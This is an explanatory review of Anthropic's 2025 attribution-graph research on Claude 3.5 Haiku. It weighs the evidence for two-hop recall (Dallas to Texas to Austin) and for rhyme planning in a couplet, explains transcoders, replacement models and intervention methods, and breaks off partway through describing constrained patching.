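# Rechecking the 2025 attribution-graph findings on two-hop recall and rhyme planning

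## How a replacement model explains a language model, and why its findings need rechecking

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Engineers choose how a large language model is trained, but nobody writes the steps by which the model answers a question, so researchers have to reconstruct those steps from the network's internal activity. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers that attempted this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a range of behaviours.

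Two of the findings concern steps that never appear in the text Haiku writes. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku appears to recall Texas and to get from Texas to Austin. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it appears to choose the rhyme word before it begins the line that ends in it. Anthropic's researchers found both steps in a replacement model, a more readable stand-in they built for Haiku, and then ran experiments on Haiku itself to check them. The findings need rechecking because the replacement model might work differently from Haiku, and the experiments might be too weak to reveal the difference.

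### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Most current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, so at any layer it equals its starting value plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and say that components "read from" it and "write to" it.

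Attention determines how strongly each position draws on each earlier one (the attention pattern) and what information moves between them. Anthropic's method traces the information but takes the pattern as given.

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. They add that this remains a hypothesis, since neurons can have mixed meanings even when there are enough for every concept. Because neurons with mixed meanings are poor units for explaining a model,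 researchers look for features instead. A feature here is a learned unit that is rarely active and often stands for something recognisable, such as "Texas".

### Transcoders and the replacement model

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) showed how to get such features with a transcoder, a second, much wider MLP trained to predict an existing MLP's output from its input while keeping nearly all of its units at zero. Each unit, or feature, has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature responds to an input, and the feature adds its decoder vector to the output in proportion to that response. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda inspected 50 random transcoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, shuffled among features from a rival method so that they could not tell which method each feature came from.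 They found a clear pattern in 41 of the 50 transcoder features, a possible pattern in eight, and none in the remaining one.

In a per-layer transcoder, a feature writes only to the output of the layer it reads from. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

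$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Here the matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds the encoder vectors, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

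At layer 3, for instance, features from layers 1, 2 and 3 contribute, with a separate decoder matrix for each of those layers. Training covers all layers together and minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on feature activity. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features. About 235 of them were active on an average token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 22%.

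The full replacement model swaps every MLP output for its reconstruction and leaves attention running as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built for an 18-layer research model, and its most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of cases. They counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, in order to exclude trivial ones. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well Haiku's replacement model matches Haiku, or how often a replacement model matches the original on ordinary text. Errors also accumulate through the layers, because a small error at layer 3 changes the input to the features at layer 4.

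For a single prompt, the researchers can build a local replacement model that reproduces the underlying model's activity and output exactly. They run the underlying model on the prompt, record the error in each reconstruction, and add these errors back as constants, called error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from that run. The match is exact by construction. It would be exact even with bad features, though the error nodes would be larger, so it is no evidence that the features do what the model does.

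### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the source's activation times a weight. With the MLPs replaced and attention frozen, no nonlinear step stands between one feature and the next, so the weight is a fixed number for that prompt. It measures how well the source's decoder vectors, after travelling through the residual stream and attention, line up with the target's encoder vector. The total input to a feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges.

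A simplified graph for the Dallas question, with invented numbers, has three features: "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin", which pushes the model towards saying "Austin". "Dallas" has activation 4 and its weight to "Texas" is 0.5, so the edge between them has strength 2. "Texas" has no other input and 2 is above its threshold, so its activation is also 2. The weight from "Texas" to "say Austin" is 1.5, which gives an edge of strength 3. "Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin" with weight 0.25, which gives an edge of strength 1. The total input to "say Austin" is therefore 4, with three quarters coming through "Texas" and one quarter directly from "Dallas". From this, a researcher can predict that switching off "Texas" will reduce the input from 4 to 1.

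Real graphs are far larger, with up to millions of edges for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. At its default setting, it removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the part of the behaviour that the graph accounts for by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so researchers group features that seem to play the same role into supernodes. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one because only the word's initial D mattered there. They grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. This grouping relies on judgement, though Lindsey and colleagues at least fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any experiment on them.

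A graph can also fail to explain much. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a chain can't be traced back past one. Graphs also miss the interesting part of a computation when it lies in where the model attends. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as successes from that quarter.

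### Why a graph is a hypothesis

Two networks can give the same answer by different steps. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one might identify Texas and then Austin, while another might have stored Austin as the answer and not use Texas. A transcoder is trained to match the underlying model's MLP outputs, which can be done in more than one way. Ameisen and colleagues call a transcoder mechanistically faithful if it also computes its outputs by the same steps as the underlying model. They concede that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could lack this property. Barez and colleagues list mechanistic faithfulness among the field's open problems, since a replacement model may contain features and pathways that do not exist in the original.

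The cross-layer design carries a risk of its own. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT folded them all into features at layer 1. The short version is easier to read, and Ameisen and colleagues count that as an advantage. But their per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if the underlying model does this too, the CLT graph leaves out a real part of the computation. (Researchers have since built toy networks in which transcoders demonstrably go wrong.)

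One way to roughly measure a replacement model's faithfulness is to make the same change inside it and the underlying model, then compare the effects. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This matters for both 2025 findings because both concern chains, such as Dallas affecting Texas and Texas affecting Austin some layers later. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead compares results when each layer of the replacement receives either the underlying model's clean residual stream or one that already contains errors from earlier replacement layers. A perfectly faithful replacement would score about the same both ways.

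### What an intervention can show

Researchers usually test a graph by intervening on the underlying model, changing something inside it during a run and observing the effect. In activation patching, they replace an internal state with the state from a run on another prompt. In steering, they add a direction to the residual stream or scale a feature up or down; scaling it to zero is called ablation. Anthropic's variant, constrained patching, holds the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, which limits what some of its tests can confirm.

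Results of this kind are easy to over-read because a model can represent information without using it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, that can tell from Haiku's internal state that the prompt concerns Texas. Perhaps the word "Dallas" always evokes Texas a little, but the model retrieves Austin directly from Dallas. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this possibility by removing information from a model's internal states, and found that good probe performance did not mean that the model used the information for its predictions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the controls. If the model uses the information, removing it should hurt the prediction more than removing the same amount of random information does, and putting it back should bring performance close to its original level.

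Inserting a representation is a stronger test than probing for one, but it tests something different from removing one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching a state from a normal run into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted state into a normal run tests whether the original state is necessary. In the guide's small example, restoring a single late neuron is enough to bring the behaviour back, but three components are necessary because the neuron depends on the other two.

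Inserting a strong enough Texas signal might make a model say Austin even if the model takes the direct route when left alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way this can happen. The direction that researchers patch may combine two unrelated parts, one that differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later layers, and another that does affect the output. Patching it can then change the output as intended, even though the model itself does not use that direction to represent the concept.

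To show that a model uses a representation, then, researchers have to disturb it in an ordinary run and find that the model does worse in the expected way. But this test can miss a representation that the model does use. In the three-feature example, "say Austin" still receives a quarter of its input with Texas switched off, and that may be enough for the right answer. A researcher who looked only at the final word would conclude that Texas did not matter, even though it had supplied most of the input. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that when several mechanisms work in parallel, one can be important without being strictly necessary.

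### Who can test what

All of these experiments need access to a model's internal activity. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, the numbers that define the trained network, so outside researchers cannot repeat the original interventions. They can apply the same method to models with public weights, and many have. In a report published on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) describes free software that draws attribution graphs for Google's Gemma-2-2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the platform by then. The group reports that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, but that small models tend to show less interesting behaviour than Haiku.

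The replacement model often differs as well. A CLT needs a separate decoder for every pair of reading and writing layers, so the compute needed to train one rises steeply with the size of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. The free software first used per-layer transcoders for this sort of model, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a later study of planning, uses them too.

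If someone looks for a Texas step or a planned rhyme in Gemma and does not find it, Gemma may lack the mechanism because it is smaller or learned from different data, or the transcoder may have missed a mechanism that is there. Neither possibility suggests that the Haiku finding was an artefact. Finding the mechanism in Gemma would make the claim about Haiku more plausible but would not test it. Researchers can, however, study the same behaviour in the same open model with and without a transcoder, and see whether the intermediate step is still there without it. Outsiders cannot make this comparison on Haiku.

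## The March 2025 claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku recalls Texas on the way to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person who hadn't memorized the answer would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two facts to answer. The intermediate entity is the unstated link between those facts, in this case Texas.

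A language model might instead have memorised the ending from a very similar sentence in its training data, or learned a looser association in which "capital" and "Dallas" together suggest Austin. The difference matters because a model that can combine facts could answer questions nobody has written down before, which it couldn't do from memorised endings alone.

### What researchers knew in 2024

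Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they changed prompts so that the description pointed to Wonder instead of someone else, and checked whether the model's internal recall of Wonder increased. To test the second, they checked whether increasing this recall made the model use its knowledge about Wonder better. They took the two effects together as a sign of two-hop reasoning.

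For certain types of relation, the models used this pathway in more than 80% of prompts, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first hop and moderate for the second hop and the whole chain. Larger models showed the first hop more clearly, while size made no clear difference to the second. A model may therefore recall Texas clearly but make little use of it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where in the network each hop takes place. On prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they found that models identify the intermediate entity, John Lennon, in early layers and only then get from Lennon to Yoko Ono in later ones. The order matters because information passes through each layer once per token. Suppose a model can look up Lennon's spouse only at layer 10 but doesn't identify Lennon until layer 15. It then has both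 facts and still can't combine them, which is the failure the title refers to. (*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) later questioned whether the hops follow the layers this neatly.)

A correct answer can also come from a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and a model could guess it just because Johansson is American. The paper argues that tests of two-hop reasoning should exclude questions a model can answer from words that often occur together. The same objection applies to the Dallas question, since Dallas and Austin are big cities in the same state and must appear together in many documents.

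Anthropic's researchers had already examined a similar question in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, they asked it for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ranked Sonnet's features by how much switching each one off reduced the model's preference for the correct answer, Sacramento, over Albany, its most likely alternative. The top five represented Kobe Bryant, California, the idea of a capital, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These features could form a chain of reasoning, but the ranking doesn't show which feature activated which, as an attribution graph does.

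### The graph for the Dallas prompt

The simplified graph for Haiku has six main groups of features, or supernodes: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The first three correspond to words in the prompt. The "capital" group includes four features that respond most strongly to that exact word and some more general ones, one of which also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province.

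The Texas features respond to Texas-related subjects such as the state's law and government, not specifically to Dallas or Austin. Lindsey and colleagues grouped them because, on this prompt, they all seemed mainly to represent Texas. The "say a capital" features push the model towards naming a capital. One favours US state capitals and another favours national ones.

Some of these features could have been grouped differently. One of the "say Austin" features responds to landmarks in central Texas, and the researchers put it in that group because its most relevant effect here was promoting the word "Austin". Another researcher might reasonably have put it with Texas, which would have made the chain look a little shorter.

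In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from "state". Separately, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both raise Austin's score, partly directly and partly by activating the "say Austin" features.

Another edge runs from Dallas straight to "say Austin", bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call this a shortcut and claim that Haiku reasons in two steps and also uses the shortcut. They found several routes operating in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated.

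Joshua Batson, one of the paper's authors, discussed the shortcut in a 2025 lecture for Stanford's *CS25*, a course on transformers. He said that the model also answers "Austin" to the ungrammatical prompt "the capital of Dallas is", so having "capital" and "Dallas" close together may be enough to produce the answer. This example is only suggestive, because Dallas could still activate Texas when the prompt doesn't mention a state. Batson also argued that the model can't be relying only on which cities occur near Dallas, because Houston also occurs near Dallas and the model doesn't answer "Houston".

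### Inhibiting each group

The researchers then tested the graph on Haiku itself. They inhibited each group in turn by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a stronger change than switching them off. They then measured the effect on the other groups and on Haiku's answer.

Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened Texas and, further along, "say Austin", but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. This supports the graph, in which two separate branches meet at Austin. But constrained patching guarantees some of the agreement between features, so Lindsey and colleagues relied most on the model's answers.

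The answers changed in sensible ways. Inhibiting Dallas made Haiku name other state capitals, and inhibiting "say a capital" made it continue the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

But these two results would also fit a model that didn't use Texas at all. If Haiku went straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to Austin, inhibiting Dallas would still leave a push towards capitals in general, with nothing to favour Austin over the rest. Inhibiting the Texas features is a better test, because the shortcut would bypass them. However, giving those features negative activations adds a signal that points away from Texas, which might lower the score of anything Texan, including Austin, whether or not Haiku normally reaches Austin through Texas.

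### Replacing Texas with another place

If Haiku reaches Austin through Texas, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. To find features for California, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. The graph had the same structure, with Oakland leading to California and California to "say Sacramento". When they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

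Other swaps worked too. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". In some cases, the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer, and these were the cases in which the new place wasn't a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism that the original prompt had set going. That seems plausible, since the prompt asks about a state and at least one of the "say a capital" features favours state capitals. (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes similar swaps in Google's open model Gemma 2.)

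A swap is stronger evidence of an intermediate step than an inhibition because it has to produce one particular new answer. Almost any serious damage to a network can make it lose the right answer, but damage is very unlikely to make it answer Sacramento when the researchers insert California and Atlanta when they insert Georgia, while the prompt still mentions Dallas. A memorised sentence about Dallas couldn't explain those answers either. Some later part of Haiku must be able to produce a place's capital from a representation of that place.

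The California features may favour Sacramento whatever the question is. Haiku stopped naming capitals when the researchers inhibited "say a capital" and left the Texas features alone, which counts against this. A more direct check would be to insert the California features into a prompt that asks for a state's largest city and see whether the model says Los Angeles.

### How much of the answer goes through Texas

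The swaps show that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much it contributes when nobody interferes. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the Texas route normally adds $t$ to Austin's score and the shortcut adds $d$. The researchers set the Texas features to $-m$ times their normal activation and the California features to $k$ times theirs. If California supports Sacramento as strongly as Texas supports Austin, Sacramento now receives $kt$ and Austin receives $d - mt$. Sacramento wins when

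$$(k + m)\,t > d$$

If the researchers only switched Texas off and gave California its normal activation ($m = 0$, $k = 1$), the swap would work only if Texas normally supplied more than half of the total $t + d$. With both multipliers at 2, it would work as long as Texas supplied more than a fifth. The multipliers are invented, and the calculation ignores everything else that affects the two scores, but it shows that a strong enough swap can succeed even when the shortcut supplies most of the total in an ordinary run. The Byzantine swap needed a stronger intervention than the Georgia one, so it is a poorer guide to Haiku's normal behaviour.

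The attribution graph contains a strength for each route, but those numbers describe the local replacement model. To estimate each route's share in Haiku, researchers would need to intervene more weakly, removing only the normal amount of Texas activity, and measure how far the probability of "Austin" falls.

### How the researchers chose the case

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They suspect similar mechanisms operate more widely but say they can't guarantee it. They call the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools", and add that even the successful ones capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. They tried to settle on each case before running its interventions, which reduces the risk that they selected cases for their good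 intervention results.

The researchers' estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts depends on what counts as insight. In the Stanford lecture, Batson put the share at about 40%, counting prompts where they could see some non-trivial part of what was happening. Neither figure estimates how often Haiku reasons in two steps, because a graph can miss steps that Haiku takes.

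The Dallas example is also an easy one, about a famous city and a well-known state. The Oakland graph and the other swaps cover more places, but they all concern a place and its capital. Yang and colleagues had found that the evidence for two-hop reasoning varied a lot between types of relation, so Haiku might well take two steps to get from Dallas to Austin but not to answer a question about a singer's mother.

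## The March 2025 claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line

The rhyme finding concerns a whole line, whereas in the Dallas question Haiku takes both steps while producing a single word. Given the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" if it always outputs the most likely token. The new line has to make sense and rhyme with "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know when Haiku picks "rabbit".

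### Improvisation and planning

A model that improvises starts the line without regard to the rhyme, then tries to end it with a word that fits both the sense and the sound. A model that plans comes up with a possible last word before starting the line, then writes a line that leads up to it.

According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, its researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected a graph with two parallel paths, one for meaning and one for rhyme, meeting at the last word. The finding is slightly more credible because they weren't looking for a plan. Next-token training doesn't rule out planning, even if improvisation seems the more natural method for a model trained to predict one token at a time. People who write couplets often have the rhyme in mind early, so a model that guesses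 the rhyme early should be better at predicting the words before it.

A model's internal state can contain information about later words even if the model isn't planning ahead. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguished two possible reasons. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. Under "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. The paper found little pre-caching in the small model GPT-2 and more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Google's Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features that served the next token directly.

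Predicting a future word from a model's internal state therefore doesn't show that the model is planning it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model can do this task without planning.

That paper defines planning by what a representation causes. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that lead up to it. For example, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas". If that representation causes the model to output "Austin" two words later, this is forward planning. It is backward planning only if the representation also causes the model to output "is", which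 is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

The finding about Haiku includes both kinds of planning, and it combines four claims:

1. Features for possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", are active at the line break, before the second line begins.
2. Changing these features changes the last word.
3. The change works only at the line break and has no effect at other tokens.
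4. The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it.

They need separate evidence because a model could satisfy some without the others. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that if steering worked at only one position, just before the rhyme, the result would be compatible with improvisation.

### The candidate words at the line break

The researchers traced the graph backwards from the output "rabbit" and found an important group of features on the newline token, the invisible character that ends the first line. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhyming with "it". These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", which feed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The full graph also has features for earlier sounds in the possible endings, such as the "ab" in "grab".

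Lindsey and colleagues describe the "rabbit" and "habit" features as ordinary features for those words, similar to what is active when Haiku reads them, so neither seems to be specialised for planning. The "rabbit" feature might therefore be active simply because carrots bring rabbits to mind. But the topic alone can't explain why both features are active, because "habit" rhymes with "rabbit" and has nothing to do with carrots.

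An intervention on the rhyme features supports this. When the researchers suppressed the features for rhyming with "it", the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell to less than a tenth of its usual peak. Constrained patching may guarantee part of that drop, so the words Haiku produced are stronger evidence. Its most likely endings for "His hunger was like a starving" became "jaguar" and "cobra", which are still animals but no longer rhyme. When the researchers also added features for an "ee" rhyme, the most likely ending was "chimpanzee", followed by "flea" and "monkey", all animals that fit the new rhyme.

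The topic probably contributes something. In some of the lines sampled without intervention, a rabbit appears early and the rhyme is a different word. The "rabbit" features may therefore influence what the line is about as well as how it ends.

### Changing the last word

The researchers tested the features at the line break in two ways. They either kept the second line as far as "starving" and had Haiku write only the ending, or had it write the whole line again and estimated the probabilities from 500 samples per experiment. To suppress a feature, they set it to minus ten or fifteen times its usual peak.

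| Change at the line break | Likeliest endings, rest of the line kept | Likeliest last words, whole line rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, others about 1% each |
| Suppress both and add "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
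| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and add an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

When the researchers kept the rest of the line and suppressed "rabbit", "habit" rose from 19% to 95%. Haiku seems to have used its other candidate, even though "like a starving habit" makes little sense. When they suppressed both candidates, no ending got more than 7%.

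"Like a starving" needs a noun, and in two of the three most likely endings with "green", Haiku adds one ("gremlin" or "rat") before "green". This let it include a word that didn't fit, even though it had only the end of the line left to write.

### Steering at other tokens

To test whether the position mattered, the researchers intervened on one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green", and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". Only the intervention at the newline token had any effect. The newline is therefore the planning site in this couplet, meaning the position whose internal state determines the later rhyme.

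This is the most surprising of the four results. If adding the "green" feature simply pushed Haiku towards saying "green", it should have worked at least as well on "starving", the word immediately before the rhyme. In the small open models that Jacopin tested, even randomly chosen features usually affected the output most at the last token of the prompt. In Haiku, steering had an effect several words earlier but none at "starving".

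A likely explanation is that the "green" feature represents the word without directly causing Haiku to output it. A later step would have to retrieve the planned word from the newline when the line is about to end. The graph doesn't show why Haiku attends to the newline at that point, because Anthropic's method treats the attention pattern as fixed.

The researchers report this test for only one poem, so it doesn't show that Haiku always plans at the newline when it writes verse. In another poem, the plan might be located at a comma or the last word of the first line, or spread over several tokens.

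### The words before the rhyme

The evidence so far would fit a model that activates features for "rabbit" early, writes the line without using them and then outputs the word at the end. To look for backward planning, the researchers made a second graph, for the word "like". In it, the same "rabbit" features at the newline fed a group of comparison features, which respond just before phrases such as "like a".

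The researchers then gave Haiku the line as far as "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit" at the newline. Haiku continued with "a powerful habit" where it had previously written "like a starving rabbit". The wording changed from "like" onward, three words before "rabbit". If Haiku picked the rhyme only when it reached the last word, we would expect the comparison to remain.

When Haiku rewrote the whole line, the effects were less clear. Without any intervention, only 22% of the sampled lines ended in "rabbit", while "habit" and "it" were both more common. The line about the starving rabbit comes from always taking the most likely token and isn't typical of what Haiku writes. Lindsey and colleagues emphasise that Haiku holds several candidates at once, which fits this spread of endings better than a firm choice of one word does.

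Suppressing "rabbit" in these samples reduced it from 22% to 2% of endings, but "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%, while "it" became more common. Suppression therefore swaps one planned word for the other when much of the line is already in place, but not when Haiku starts the line afresh. Haiku also may not need to plan every ending, since it can repeat the last word of the first line, "it", as about a third of the unmodified samples did.

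Adding "green" had a much larger effect. Of the rewritten lines, 73% ended with "green", such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The lines changed from beginning to end, and many led naturally to the new word.

The researchers also tried this on a random sample of 25 other poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site. Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One poem began with the moon casting its gentle light, which Haiku originally rhymed with "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." If the researchers tried both words in every poem, there were 50 cases, and sampling error alone could move the figure by about 13 percentage points either way. The scoring may also have been a little loose, because one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

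Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. On the carrot couplet, Haiku meets both conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires the representation to influence every token between itself and the planned word. The graph for "like" covers one of those tokens. The rewritten lines suggest a wider influence but don't show it for each word.

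### Using a plan and following an inserted one

Suppressing "rabbit" and inserting "green" test different things. Suppression disturbs features that were already active. Haiku then ends fewer lines in "rabbit" and no longer writes the comparison that led to it, so it had probably been using those features.

The researchers took the "green" feature from a different poem. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it" and wasn't one of Haiku's own candidates, so inserting it at the line break shows that Haiku can write towards a word it didn't choose. This is good evidence that Haiku has a mechanism for following a plan, since it is very unlikely to have acquired one during the experiment. But the result doesn't show how often Haiku makes its own plans. The 70% figure is the share of cases in which Haiku followed an inserted word, not the share of poems in which it plans.

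The suppression results are more direct evidence of what Haiku normally does, but they come from a single couplet. As in the Texas experiment, the large negative values may also have done more than remove the concept. Here they might have made Haiku less likely to compare anything to an animal, whether or not it had been planning to end on one.

It is also unclear how Haiku places the planned word at the end of the line. Some of the lines it wrote with the "green" feature inserted have the word in the middle, such as "to him it looked green and not red". The feature seems to supply the idea of green, and something else has to reserve the word for the rhyme. The graph for "like" contains features that respond when a rhyming line is nearing its end, and these may help to do that.

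### The poems with no visible plan

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for the words Haiku planned in the other poems, or that Haiku may not always plan.

The first explanation is quite plausible. Even a very large transcoder can lack a feature for a less common word, and the plan would then be hidden in the error nodes. If so, Haiku plans in more than half of the poems, perhaps in nearly all of them. But improvisation is also plausible, especially when the first line ends in a sound with dozens of rhymes, since one of them is likely to fit when Haiku reaches the end of the next line. Each explanation could be true of some poems.

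The test on 25 random poems doesn't show whether Haiku sometimes has no plan or has one that the transcoder misses. Haiku might follow an inserted word equally well whether the word replaced an existing plan or filled a gap. A better test would use the poems in which the researchers found no plan. It would replace Haiku's entire internal state at the line break with the state from another poem that has the same rhyme sound but usually leads Haiku to a different last word. This would carry over any plan held there, including one the transcoder missed. If Haiku then switched to the other poem's word, missing features would be the better explanation.

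Anthropic has since looked for a plan without using a transcoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found signs of a planned "rabbit" at the line break in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. But they used the same carrot couplet, so their result doesn't show what Haiku does in the poems where researchers haven't detected a plan.

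## What the first interventions on the models themselves could confirm

When Anthropic's researchers inhibited the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features became less active and Haiku named other state capitals. The change in the answer is evidence about Haiku, but the Texas features could have become less active even if the attribution graph was wrong.

The features belong to the transcoder, not to Haiku. Researchers measure a feature in Haiku by comparing Haiku's residual stream with the feature's encoder vector, and they change it by adding or subtracting multiples of its decoder vectors. If the decoder vectors for "Dallas" overlap with the encoder vector for "Texas", subtracting the "Dallas" vectors lowers the "Texas" reading by arithmetic alone, regardless of how Haiku uses either feature.

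### Constrained patching step by step

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so researchers have to change it in several places at once. The simplest method would be to add a multiple of its decoder vector at each layer while the model runs. Ameisen and colleagues rejected this because it can count the same effect twice. For example, if a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the model's own layer 3 partly responds to layer 2, changing layer 2 would already alter layer 3's output. The researcher would then add the feature's layer-3 contribution on top of that change.

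Constrained patching avoids this by working out the changed outputs in advance:

1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. In each recorded MLP output in that range, replace the feature's usual contribution with the one it would make at its new activation.
3. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in the range at these edited values and the attention patterns at their recorded ones. The MLPs after the range run freely.
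4. Measure the other features and the model's output.

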